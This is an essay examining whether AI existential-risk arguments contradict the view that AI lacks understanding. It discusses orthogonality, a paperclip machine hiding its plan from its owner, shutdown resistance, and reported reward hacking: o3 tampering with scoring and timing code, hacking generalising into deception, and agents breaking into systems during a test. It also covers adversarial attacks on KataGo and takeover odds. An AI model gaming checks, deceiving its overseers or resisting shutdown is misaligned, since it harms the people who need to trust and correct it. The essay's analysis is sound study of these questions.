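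This argument, though, depends mostly on the AI's *belief* that it is unconscious. An unconscious AI that mistakenly believed itself conscious could reach the same terrible conclusion, and a conscious one that believed itself unconscious might let people switch it off. The argument also covers only selfish or moral reasons for resisting shutdown. A machine that doesn't care about itself could still resist because it can't finish its task if it is switched off.

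### Agreeing with Searle and worrying anyway

Some people accept Searle's view of machine minds but are not reassured by it. Floridi, the other author he reviewed, wrote an angry letter to The New York Review of Books in which he agreed that digital systems cannot think or know, and called them no cleverer than a toaster. But he thought the pressing problem was how much these systems can increasingly achieve because people have rebuilt so much of the world to suit them. In his published reply, Searle defended his view that information depends on conscious minds and didn't address Floridi's point. O'Gorman also accepts that computers have no psychological reality, but he isn't reassured, because people already treat them as if they had beliefs and desires. Neither he nor Floridi was predicting human extinction.

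Bishop is the clearest example of someone who holds both claims that critics call inconsistent. He defends the Chinese Room argument, believes that computers will never understand anything, and rejects Stephen Hawking's fear that machines will outsmart and replace us. Yet he writes that Hawking was right to warn of an existential danger, which Bishop sees in the "artificial stupidity" of autonomous weapons.

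One of Bishop's examples, from a Human Rights Watch report, is a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would understand what was happening. An autonomous weapon might detect two armed figures and a third running towards it, and open fire. Bishop fears that machines which misread each other in this way could turn a border incident into a war before anyone could step in. He illustrates how quickly automated systems can escalate with two pricing programs on Amazon that kept responding to each other's prices until an out-of-print book about flies cost $23,698,655.93.

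Searle's two claims are consistent because both rest on the machine's lack of understanding. The weapon is dangerous because it doesn't understand what it detects, and it can harm the children without wanting to. He can even accept that a robot uprising would require motives, since this catastrophe is an accident caused by people delegating a decision to a machine.

His evidence for a danger on that scale is weaker. A system might learn to recognise toy guns and frightened parents without feeling anything, so his example is an objection to weapons with poor recognition more than to all unfeeling machines. He also cites armed robots that South Korea had installed on its border with the North, but according to the news report he quotes, people operated them remotely from a nearby command centre. The worst outcome he describes is a "potentially nuclear" confrontation, and he does not argue that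 it would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

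## The charge that the risk argument makes AI both clever and uncomprehending

Bishop worries about weapons too stupid to tell a toy gun from a real one, but the best-known argument for existential risk concerns a machine much cleverer than people. In the stock example, somebody gives an AI the goal of making paperclips, and it becomes so capable that nobody can stop it from turning everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. A person can fear this outcome without thinking that AI understands nothing. Critics reply that the story still depends on a failure of understanding, because the machine knows enough physics, engineering and psychology to defeat humanity but misses something that any child could tell it.

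Critics who make this charge disagree about what the AI that makes paperclips fails to understand. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think it should realise that paperclips are not worth killing for. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it should at least realise that nobody wanted that many paperclips. These complaints need separate answers, since it is much easier to know what the people you work for want than to know what is good.

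### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent is intelligent in this sense if it is good at finding ways to achieve its goals, whether or not they are worth achieving. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal pursued for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. Bostrom imagines one agent that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that cares only about calculating more digits of pi.

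The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The standard formula for rational choice shows why the two things look separable. An agent gives each possible action *a* an expected utility,

EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o),

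and takes the action with the highest total. P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *o*, and U(o) is how much that outcome counts by the agent's goal. A more intelligent agent has more accurate probabilities and thinks of better actions, but nothing in the formula changes U. If U counts paperclips, more intelligence means more paperclips.

The thesis doesn't require morality to be a matter of taste. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be a superb planner whether or not he is irrational. Some people believe that anyone who fully comprehends a moral fact is moved to act on it. Bostrom's reply to them is similar, that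 an AI could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to comprehend such facts. So he openly allows for a brilliant machine that fails to understand something important, which is consistent as long as defeating people doesn't require that kind of understanding.

The orthogonality thesis is also modest. Bostrom says in a footnote that he claims only that most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not that each would be easy to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a switch from this claim to the much stronger one that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair, because showing that something is possible does not show how likely it is.

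Bostrom adds the *instrumental convergence thesis* to explain why a machine with a strange goal could be dangerous. The thesis is that certain intermediate aims help with nearly any final goal. One such aim is to stay running, which Russell argues a capable system would try to do. Another is to keep the final goal unchanged, because a machine that aims to make paperclips will make fewer of them if its goal changes.

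### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true if read charitably. Their complaint is that the charitable reading gives "intelligence" a different meaning in each, and an argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through proves nothing. (Banks are safe places for money, and the river has two banks, but nobody should leave his savings beside the river.)

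They say that "intelligence" in the first premise means *general intelligence*, the whole range of human mental abilities. Superintelligence is a greater degree of the same abilities, and Bostrom's 2014 book defines it as an intellect that far exceeds people's in virtually every domain of interest. In the second premise, "intelligence" means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

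Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence is enough for both parts of the risk argument. They point out that superhuman game-playing programs already exist and threaten nobody, because a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. They then discuss the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's story of a computer whose goal is to maximise its performance at chess. The computer becomes dangerous only once it considers its electricity supply and its opponents' psychology, and concludes that killing everyone would be the safest way to win. Müller and Cannon call this looking beyond the board "widening the frame". They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A machine that could beat humanity, they argue, would have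 to be like the general. They ask why a machine that can widen the frame from chess to its electricity supply could not widen it again and consider whether winning at chess matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the charge with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On the standard picture, this machine can work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently can't work out that an honest win is more honourable than a bought one, that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon find this division arbitrary.

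In their view, then, a machine is either too narrow to be an existential threat or broad enough to reconsider its plans and drop them. They still think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, which might amount to a catastrophe, if people design it or use it badly. They also say they may have made a mistake, and Cannon posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where the standard argument has many defenders, to see whether readers could find one. His post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, puts the conclusion in a weaker form, that a superintelligence *might* have a goal at odds with human existence, which is all a claim about risk needs. To refute it, a critic has to show that no sufficiently intelligent machine would keep such a goal, not just that many would drop it.

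### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon listed four things that a defender could say about an intelligent agent and its goals: that it can't reflect on them, that it can but doesn't, that it reflects but never revises them, or that it revises them but doesn't act on the change. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, responds that a superintelligence can reflect on its goals because it can do whatever people can. He takes a machine's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve, so it will act on any new goal it adopts. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, since that may depend on its design. The dispute is therefore about whether reflection would lead it to revise its goals.

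He thinks it rarely would. Suppose something prompts the paperclip machine to consider protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. If keeping its goal would produce a billion and switching would produce a thousand, it keeps its goal, and its reflection has made people no safer.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. Otherwise, it will smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The machine accepts because its original goal is to have more paperclips, and accepting leads to more of them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with two colleagues, separates two versions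 of the thesis. The strong version holds that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence whatever the environment, and the captor's offer is a counterexample to it. The weak version holds only that each pair is compatible in some environment, which the example doesn't refute.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't rise above its narrow goal of making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips, but must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This answer comes close to making his claim true by definition. He later admits to "a bit of circularity", because he is assuming that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he set out to defend.

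On the two lists of thoughts, he distinguishes being able to consider a proposition from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from concluding that it is. Similarly, he says, the Go machine could consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility" and would conclude that it doesn't, because to this machine negative utility means winning fewer games. This is the weakest part of his reply. People who say that killing everyone is bad don't mean that it loses Go games, and a machine that could only take it that way would have failed to understand them. He argues more convincingly a page later that the machine can correctly believe that the killing would cause great suffering, or would break the Ten Commandments, and still do it, because its goal doesn't depend on either.

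Häggström argues that reflection can save us only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but can't rule it out, and concedes that if it is true, the paperclip machine would probably abandon its goal. Even then people might not be safe. Bostrom's book considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure, in which case a moral superintelligence would have reason to rebuild all available matter, including human brains, into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

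Neither premise fails in the way that Müller and Cannon claim. They show that a generally intelligent machine could think about its goals, but to defeat the second premise they need to show that it would also change them for the better. Their evidence is that people sometimes do. But people care about many things at once, and someone who gives up a bad ambition usually judges it by something else they already care about. In Müller and Cannon's own example, an adult playing chess with a young child lets the child win. The adult looks beyond the game and considers the child's happiness, which he cared about before the game began. A machine whose only final goal is winning could look just as far beyond the game and find no reason against winning.

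This defence works best for a machine with a single fixed goal, and nobody knows whether people will build one. Bostrom remarks that people seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps often because they don't know exactly what those goals are. A machine with a jumble of half-formed tendencies might drift too. Müller and Cannon could easily be right that such a machine would revise its goals, but it might revise them for the worse. Häggström passes on the researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion to picture a machine's goal moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. It can settle almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, but in only one place if the Tall Order holds. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, some good for us and some terrible.

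The first premise, that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of control, gets much less scrutiny than it deserves. Müller and Cannon grant it, and Häggström accepts it too. Their exchange therefore supports only the conditional conclusion that if people build such a machine and can't control it, its intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

### Pinker, Loosemore and the stupid genius

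Pinker attacks the first premise. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he argues that an AI that wanted to take over the world would be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people gave it control of factories, power supplies and robots. He also accepts something very like the orthogonality thesis. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes, to argue against the fear that a clever machine would naturally want to dominate us. He thinks ambition comes from natural selection and that a machine needn't have any. This is a good reply to stories about robot tyrants, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, who predicts that a machine with no ambition would still gather resources if they helped it to make paperclips.

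Pinker calls the paperclip story "self-refuting". He says it requires people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet idiotic enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. It also requires an AI brilliant enough to turn one element into another and rebuild people's brains, but "so imbecilic" that it causes a disaster by misunderstanding something simple. He adds that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't forget to install it.

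The computer scientist Richard Loosemore had made the second complaint at greater length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The paper starts from a warning that a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Gary Marcus had described a similar scenario, with an intravenous drip, in a 2012 *New Yorker* article. Loosemore finds a "glaring inconsistency" between a machine too intelligent to stop and a machine that thinks benevolence might mean forcing such a life on people. He argues that we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this. Hibbard, whose reply to Searle stressed how dangerous a machine's behaviour could be, had made a similar objection in 2006. He was responding to Yudkowsky, who had imagined an AI that learns about happiness from pictures of smiling faces and ends up filling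 the galaxy with tiny smileys. Hibbard asked how an AI could control a galaxy if it couldn't tell a smiley from a face.

Loosemore's main argument starts from the premise that any intelligent system working in the real world will know that its reasoning can go wrong, because some of its concepts are vague, its probability estimates are often wrong, and it has to cut its searches short. Suppose the programmers tell the machine that its plan for the drips conflicts violently with what they intended, and that a design error must have led to it. The disaster goes ahead only if the machine replies "I don't care". Loosemore thinks this reply amounts to a belief that the machine's own conclusions can't be mistaken, which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that no coherent system could hold that belief while knowing how fallible it is.

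He blames the scenarios on a particular picture of AI, in which a logic engine works on explicit statements and maximises a number. He expects a mind to work more like a brain, with many small parts that settle on an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once. Context would then shape its motives, and no single badly written line could ruin them. He counts zero logic engines with general intelligence and about seven billion brain-like minds that have it.

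*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum reply to Loosemore, says that he has misread the people he criticises, because Yudkowsky doesn't expect the AI to be too sure of itself or to ignore what the programmers say. Yudkowsky expects it to listen, to fully understand that they never wanted the drips, and to know that they now regard its goal as a mistake. It goes ahead anyway because nobody programmed it to want what the programmers wanted.

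People often understand an instruction and still act against it. A salesman on commission may know exactly what his employer means by "look after the customers" and still sell an old man insurance he doesn't need. Explaining the instruction again won't help. The salesman is also one of Loosemore's seven billion, so a mind that works by weak constraints can still behave this way.

### Misreading an order and aiming at something else

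The paperclip story can be read in two ways, and the AI is both clever and uncomprehending in only one of them. In an example with invented numbers, the owner of a small factory wants 1,000 paperclips, and her machine can choose from three plans.

| Plan | Paperclips if it works | Chance that it works | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the order | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Seize the world's steel openly | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
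| Seize the world's steel secretly | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 |

On one reading, the machine aims to do what its owner meant, but mistakenly believes she wants as many paperclips as possible. It has no reason to hide, so it announces that it is taking the steel, and she shouts at it to stop. Her shouting is excellent evidence about what she meant, and a clever machine would work out what she meant before she objected. The danger therefore falls as the machine's intelligence rises. Pinker and Loosemore are right about this machine, and it would be a poor basis for an argument that AI poses an existential threat.

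On the other reading, the machine aims at paperclips and has no false beliefs about its owner. It knows that she wants 1,000 and that she will switch it off if she sees it trying to take the steel. Because of this knowledge, the open plan scores only 100 and the machine chooses the secret one. If it understood her less well, it would not expect her to interfere, so it would take the steel openly and she would switch it off. So understanding better what people meant makes this machine *more* dangerous. "Know" and "aim" can be meant in the same functional sense as a chess program's as-if goals, so the example doesn't depend on consciousness.

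The table also bears on Pinker's point about testing. Suppose the secret plan has less than one chance in a thousand of working. Its expected yield is then below 1,000, and the machine does best by filling the order. An owner who tested it at that stage would see it do as it was told. The machine could become dangerous later without any change in its goal, if the plan's chance of working rose. So careful, competent people could test such a machine and still be wrong about it.

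An obvious response is to tell the machine to make paperclips *in the way the owner means*. Loosemore similarly suggests code that makes the AI check with its programmers before it acts. He quotes Yudkowsky's worry that the AI might satisfy such code by rewiring the programmers to say yes, and reasonably asks why it would rewire their brains before checking whether they minded. If the check comes first, the plan never starts. Yudkowsky's worry applies to a machine that treats the programmers' approval as another quantity to maximise. People can avoid building such a machine, but they have to get the design right themselves. The machine's later intelligence can't help them, because by then it already has its aim. Defenders of the standard argument used to add that an early, crude system wouldn't understand an instruction to do what people mean.

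Language models have made that last point look dated. Users give a chatbot an instruction like "make paperclips" as a sentence rather than a formula, and the model usually interprets it sensibly, long before it could take over anything. But understanding an instruction doesn't determine which goals a model pursues. Training shapes those goals, often by rewarding high scores on a measure that only approximates what people want.

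### Models that know what the user wanted

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the task's designer didn't intend. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, reported many examples by recent models, including OpenAI's o3. One task was to make a program run faster. The scoring code computed the correct output, then timed o3's version and checked its output against the correct one. Instead of writing a faster program, o3 wrote code that searched the running test for the correct output, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

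On RE-Bench, a set of difficult tasks in AI research engineering, o3 tried something of this kind in about 30% of 128 runs, including every run of one task. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR thought the difference was probably partly because the model could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. When METR asked o3 ten times whether what it had done was in line with the user's intentions, its answer was no every time.

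The ten answers show that o3 could tell the difference between what it did and what the user wanted, but not that it had this difference in mind while writing the code. Being asked is itself a hint that something was wrong, and many people recognize what they did only when questioned about it. Finding out would require looking inside the model as it works, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude. Still, a misreading of the instructions is a poor explanation for code that searches for the marker's answer.

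Cheating of this sort can spread. Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on low-stakes examples of reward hacking led it to hack in new ways, and sometimes to behave harmfully in situations that had nothing to do with scores. Because they taught the cheating on purpose, their result doesn't show how often it spreads in ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same year that models that learned reward hacking while training with software tools could also develop deception and something like sabotage, though only under some conditions. Cheating was still occurring in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

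These results count against the view that a machine which understands an order will therefore carry it out, but they are much weaker evidence for the paperclip machine. A system with the one fixed goal of maximising its score would cheat whenever that raised its score. o3 mostly didn't cheat, and its rate of cheating varied enormously between sets of tasks. That looks more like a bad habit that appears when there is an opportunity, and better training may remove it. METR's examples were also conspicuous enough for people to catch. We can't tell from a test of o3 whether a superintelligence would understand far better what people want, and so be easier to train, or would find loopholes that nobody notices.

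The results may matter more for Müller and Cannon. They suggest that one way to repair the standard argument is to suppose that an AI could see that its goal was wrong but lack any motivation to change course, like a person with a weak will. They doubt that moral insight can come without moral motivation, and say that anyone who relies on that possibility needs to argue for it. A model that cheats on a programming task and then correctly says that the user didn't want this comes fairly close to an example. But knowing what a user wanted is not moral insight, and o3 may not have made the judgement until somebody asked. The case still shows that a system can judge its own conduct correctly without that judgement having governed what it did.

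## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

Müller and Cannon pointed out that programs already play some games better than any person without threatening anyone. Such programs can still test the ability premise. If a system that only matches patterns cannot outdo people who understand, it should not be able to beat a human champion at the board game Go.

TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?*, published soon after the one-sentence statement of 2023, openly relies on the premise. It argues that language models only predict the next word from the statistics of their training text. They can pass bar exams "without knowing anything about the law" because that text contains similar questions and answers. They fail when a task doesn't fit those statistics, and the article gives the example of a legal brief in which ChatGPT cited six invented cases.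 It concludes that "guessing the next word is just not sufficient to take over the world," and adds that the models could never exceed human intelligence because all they "know" comes from fallible people.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* argues that computers without self-awareness already beat people at chess and Go, and will probably manage whatever else people think requires self-awareness. It adds that a submarine could fire its missiles at you even if you proved that it doesn't truly swim. This answers an objection about consciousness, but TechTalks objects that the models lack knowledge and reasoning, which belong to functional understanding. A better answer would be a program that beats experts despite lacking some basic piece of functional understanding.

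### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the great players, four games to one. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, is among the strongest of its successors.

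KataGo has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move, which amounts to a guess at the best one, and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search then explores what might happen next. It builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and at each fork where KataGo is to move it follows the move with the highest

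average estimate so far + α × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of positions the search has examined beyond that move, N is the sum of n over all moves available at that point, and α sets how much the search explores. When it is the opponent's turn, a mirrored version of the formula picks the move that looks worst for KataGo.

Suppose α is 1 and the search has examined 100 positions, 91 after move A and 9 after move B. A has an average estimate of 0.60 and a probability of 0.8, so it scores 0.60 + 0.8 × 10/92, or about 0.69. B has an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.2, so it scores 0.50 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.70. The search looks at B next because it has hardly examined B, even though A seems better so far. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most. Programmers measure effort in *visits*, roughly the number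 of positions examined for each move.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to what the search chose and its estimates of who will win closer to the actual result. KataGo has played more than 95 million training games since November 2020, according to its website. It didn't learn from records of human play, so TechTalks's claim that language models can't surpass the people they learn from doesn't apply to it.

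### The ring

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. While searching, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win, then let KataGo search increasingly deeply. In the games, the attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

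The attacker first won on a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the attacker more points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program.

The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, usually around a small group of the attacker's own. It then fills in the empty points next to the ring until it can capture the whole ring, which decides the game. A human player would notice the danger and save the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

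The attacker won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo with the search switched off. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even with ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes a version that needed 8% and won 94 games out of 100.

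The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats a program that beats professionals. So it wins by exploiting one particular weakness in that program.

People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. He studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, relaying the newspaper's report, says he won 14 games out of 15. He also beat a KataGo program on a public Go server more than 90% of the time, and once won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anybody. Pelrine had a stake in the result, but other people have since repeated the trick against KataGo and several other leading programs.

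### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to fix this weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits of search per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, the attacker won again with a slightly different ring.

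Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of Wu's repair and two remedies of their own. First, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, which it faced in 18% of its games, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The second remedy responded to Wu's suggestion that KataGo's network, which works outwards from small patches of the board, might judge a group's safety by a local method that breaks down when the group is large. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

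None of the remedies was enough. The table gives the win rates of attackers against each version of the program.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring practice | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
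| The same | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, with new ring positions added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean that practice made KataGo worse. The repairs helped a little. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the KataGo from the arms race, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. They also found an attack that didn't involve rings, in which the December 2023 KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't take one back because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games at 512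 visits but fewer against deeper search.

People find all the ring variants about equally easy to defend against, and an experienced player can explain the defence to a novice, but each new variant was a new problem for KataGo. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. Wu is more cautious about treating the variants as a single thing. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' account for general readers, he wrote that the number of different ring fights is enormous and that which one an attacker finds is fairly arbitrary. Wang and colleagues compared a ring with a nearly identical position in which one changed stone broke it, and found that a few of the network's internal signals clearly differed. This suggests that KataGo has learned something about rings, but what it has learned is unreliable.

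Go programs have missed other basic ideas besides rings. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, often mishandled ladders, a pattern beginners learn. KataGo handles ladders better, partly because its developers supplied the concept themselves by building in a feature that marks the stones a ladder would capture.

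Outside contributors released strong new networks for KataGo in March and April 2026, and these may be harder to beat with a ring than the ones Tseng and colleagues tested. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. But The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start, and that some analysts had thought a person might need six. He won by concentrating on territory and avoiding complicated fights. Before the match he said that beating AI in an even game is "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

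### Winning without a concept

KataGo beats champions at Go, yet it has lost a huge ring of stones to an amateur. A system can therefore outdo experts while missing a concept that novices can learn. This refutes the usual argument for the ability premise, in which people point to a ridiculous mistake and infer that the system can't be capable of much.

Someone who accepts the premise might reply that KataGo does understand Go, in the functional sense, apart from a few gaps. This is plausible, because Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nearly every game reaches a position new to KataGo, and it usually plays well there. But the reply doesn't support TechTalks's argument that language models know nothing because they make absurd mistakes and their training only fits statistics. KataGo also makes absurd mistakes, and its network also learned only by adjusting numbers to improve its predictions.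 If KataGo understands Go anyway, a language model might understand the law despite inventing cases. If it doesn't, a system without understanding has outplayed people who have it.

A better defence is that KataGo doesn't only match patterns. Without the search, the 2022 network played about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. That is remarkable for a trained guess, but the program needed the search to become much stronger than any human. So pattern matching alone may have limits, but a product built on it doesn't necessarily have the same limits, because engineers can add a search or other tools, as they did with KataGo.

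TechTalks also says that machine-learning models do one thing and do it well, and a program that wins at Go is consistent with that claim. Taking over the world would involve many different tasks. KataGo could play millions of practice games because the rules of Go never change, both players see the whole board, and the computer can score the result instantly. Nobody can practice overthrowing a government that way. Astral Codex Ten similarly concedes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go but couldn't have learned to invent rockets, because rocketry isn't a game that a program can play against itself. The Go results therefore defeat a common argument for the ability premise, but only a system acting in the world could show that the premise is false for open-ended tasks.

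### How much comfort the weakness gives

The losses support a weaker premise, that a system with gaps in its understanding is less reliable than its usual results suggest, and therefore less of a threat. The two claims are still consistent, but this premise is a reason to lower the estimate of the risk.

People who understand a lot are unreliable too. Shin lost the first game of his match because of one mistake in a corner, after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%. No opponent can make Shin repeat that mistake whenever they like, but one who knows about the ring can do something like that to KataGo. This weakness doesn't show in KataGo's excellent average results.

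This matters most for a long struggle between an AI and the people trying to stop it. Suppose a takeover requires fifty steps and fails if any one of them fails. An AI that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 0.99⁵⁰ chance of completing all fifty, or about 60%. At 90% per step, its chance is about 0.5%. These figures are too high if its opponents can choose some of the steps, because they will steer it towards whatever it does badly, as Pelrine did with KataGo.

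But opponents have to know what the AI does badly. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before their attacker found it. The attacker needed about a million games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from their losses. People facing a hostile AI might have no copy of it to practise on, and it might change before they had finished. They might be able to practise on a similar system, since Pelrine's trick also worked against other programs, but a weakness that takes years to find would not protect them from a catastrophe that takes months.

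The attacker's record also counts against the ability premise. It plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it defeats KataGo, one of the best players in the world, because it needs only one weakness and KataGo has to defend all of them. An AI looking for a way into a power grid would have the same advantage. It wouldn't need to understand electricity as well as the engineers do if it found one vulnerability they had left open.

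How useful this advantage is depends on the consequences of failure. If an AI has a 1% chance of success each time and can make 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A criminal who uses an AI to attack 300 companies is roughly in this position, so an unreliable tool can still work for him. An AI acting against its owners might not get a second attempt, because they could switch it off after the first failure. Breaking into one company is also very far from ending civilisation. One success would be enough for that only if the damage then spread without further help, as a new disease might, or if it gave the AI control of something that could kill most people at once. Otherwise the AI would have to keep succeeding against people who were by then looking for its weaknesses.

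## Automated missile warning and the danger of acting without understanding

A blind spot like the one that helps KataGo's opponents is dangerous in a machine that people depend on. Suppose a country lets a computer decide whether it is under nuclear attack, and the computer does not understand what an attack is. That lack of understanding is no comfort, because it could get everyone killed. This is the strongest answer to the charge of inconsistency, and the usual example is a Soviet false alarm in 1983.

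### The false alarm of September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow where a computer analysed data from satellites that watched American missile fields. Korducki (2025) explains in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that the system was supposed to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide whether to react. Tensions were high that month because the Soviets had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

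Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the alarm went off and the screen in front of Petrov turned bright red. The computer had registered the launch of an American missile, then registered four more. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command.

The satellites detected launches by the heat of a rocket's exhaust. According to the usual explanation of the error, the sun, a satellite and some high clouds lined up that night so that sunlight reflected from the clouds looked like exhaust. The program classified the signal as its designers had programmed it to, but they hadn't allowed for that alignment.

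Petrov judged that the alarm was false. He later said his main reason was that the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites. Minutes later the ground radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual. Physics Today calls his judgement a hunch, which seems fair, since he had to make it before the radar could show whether he was right.

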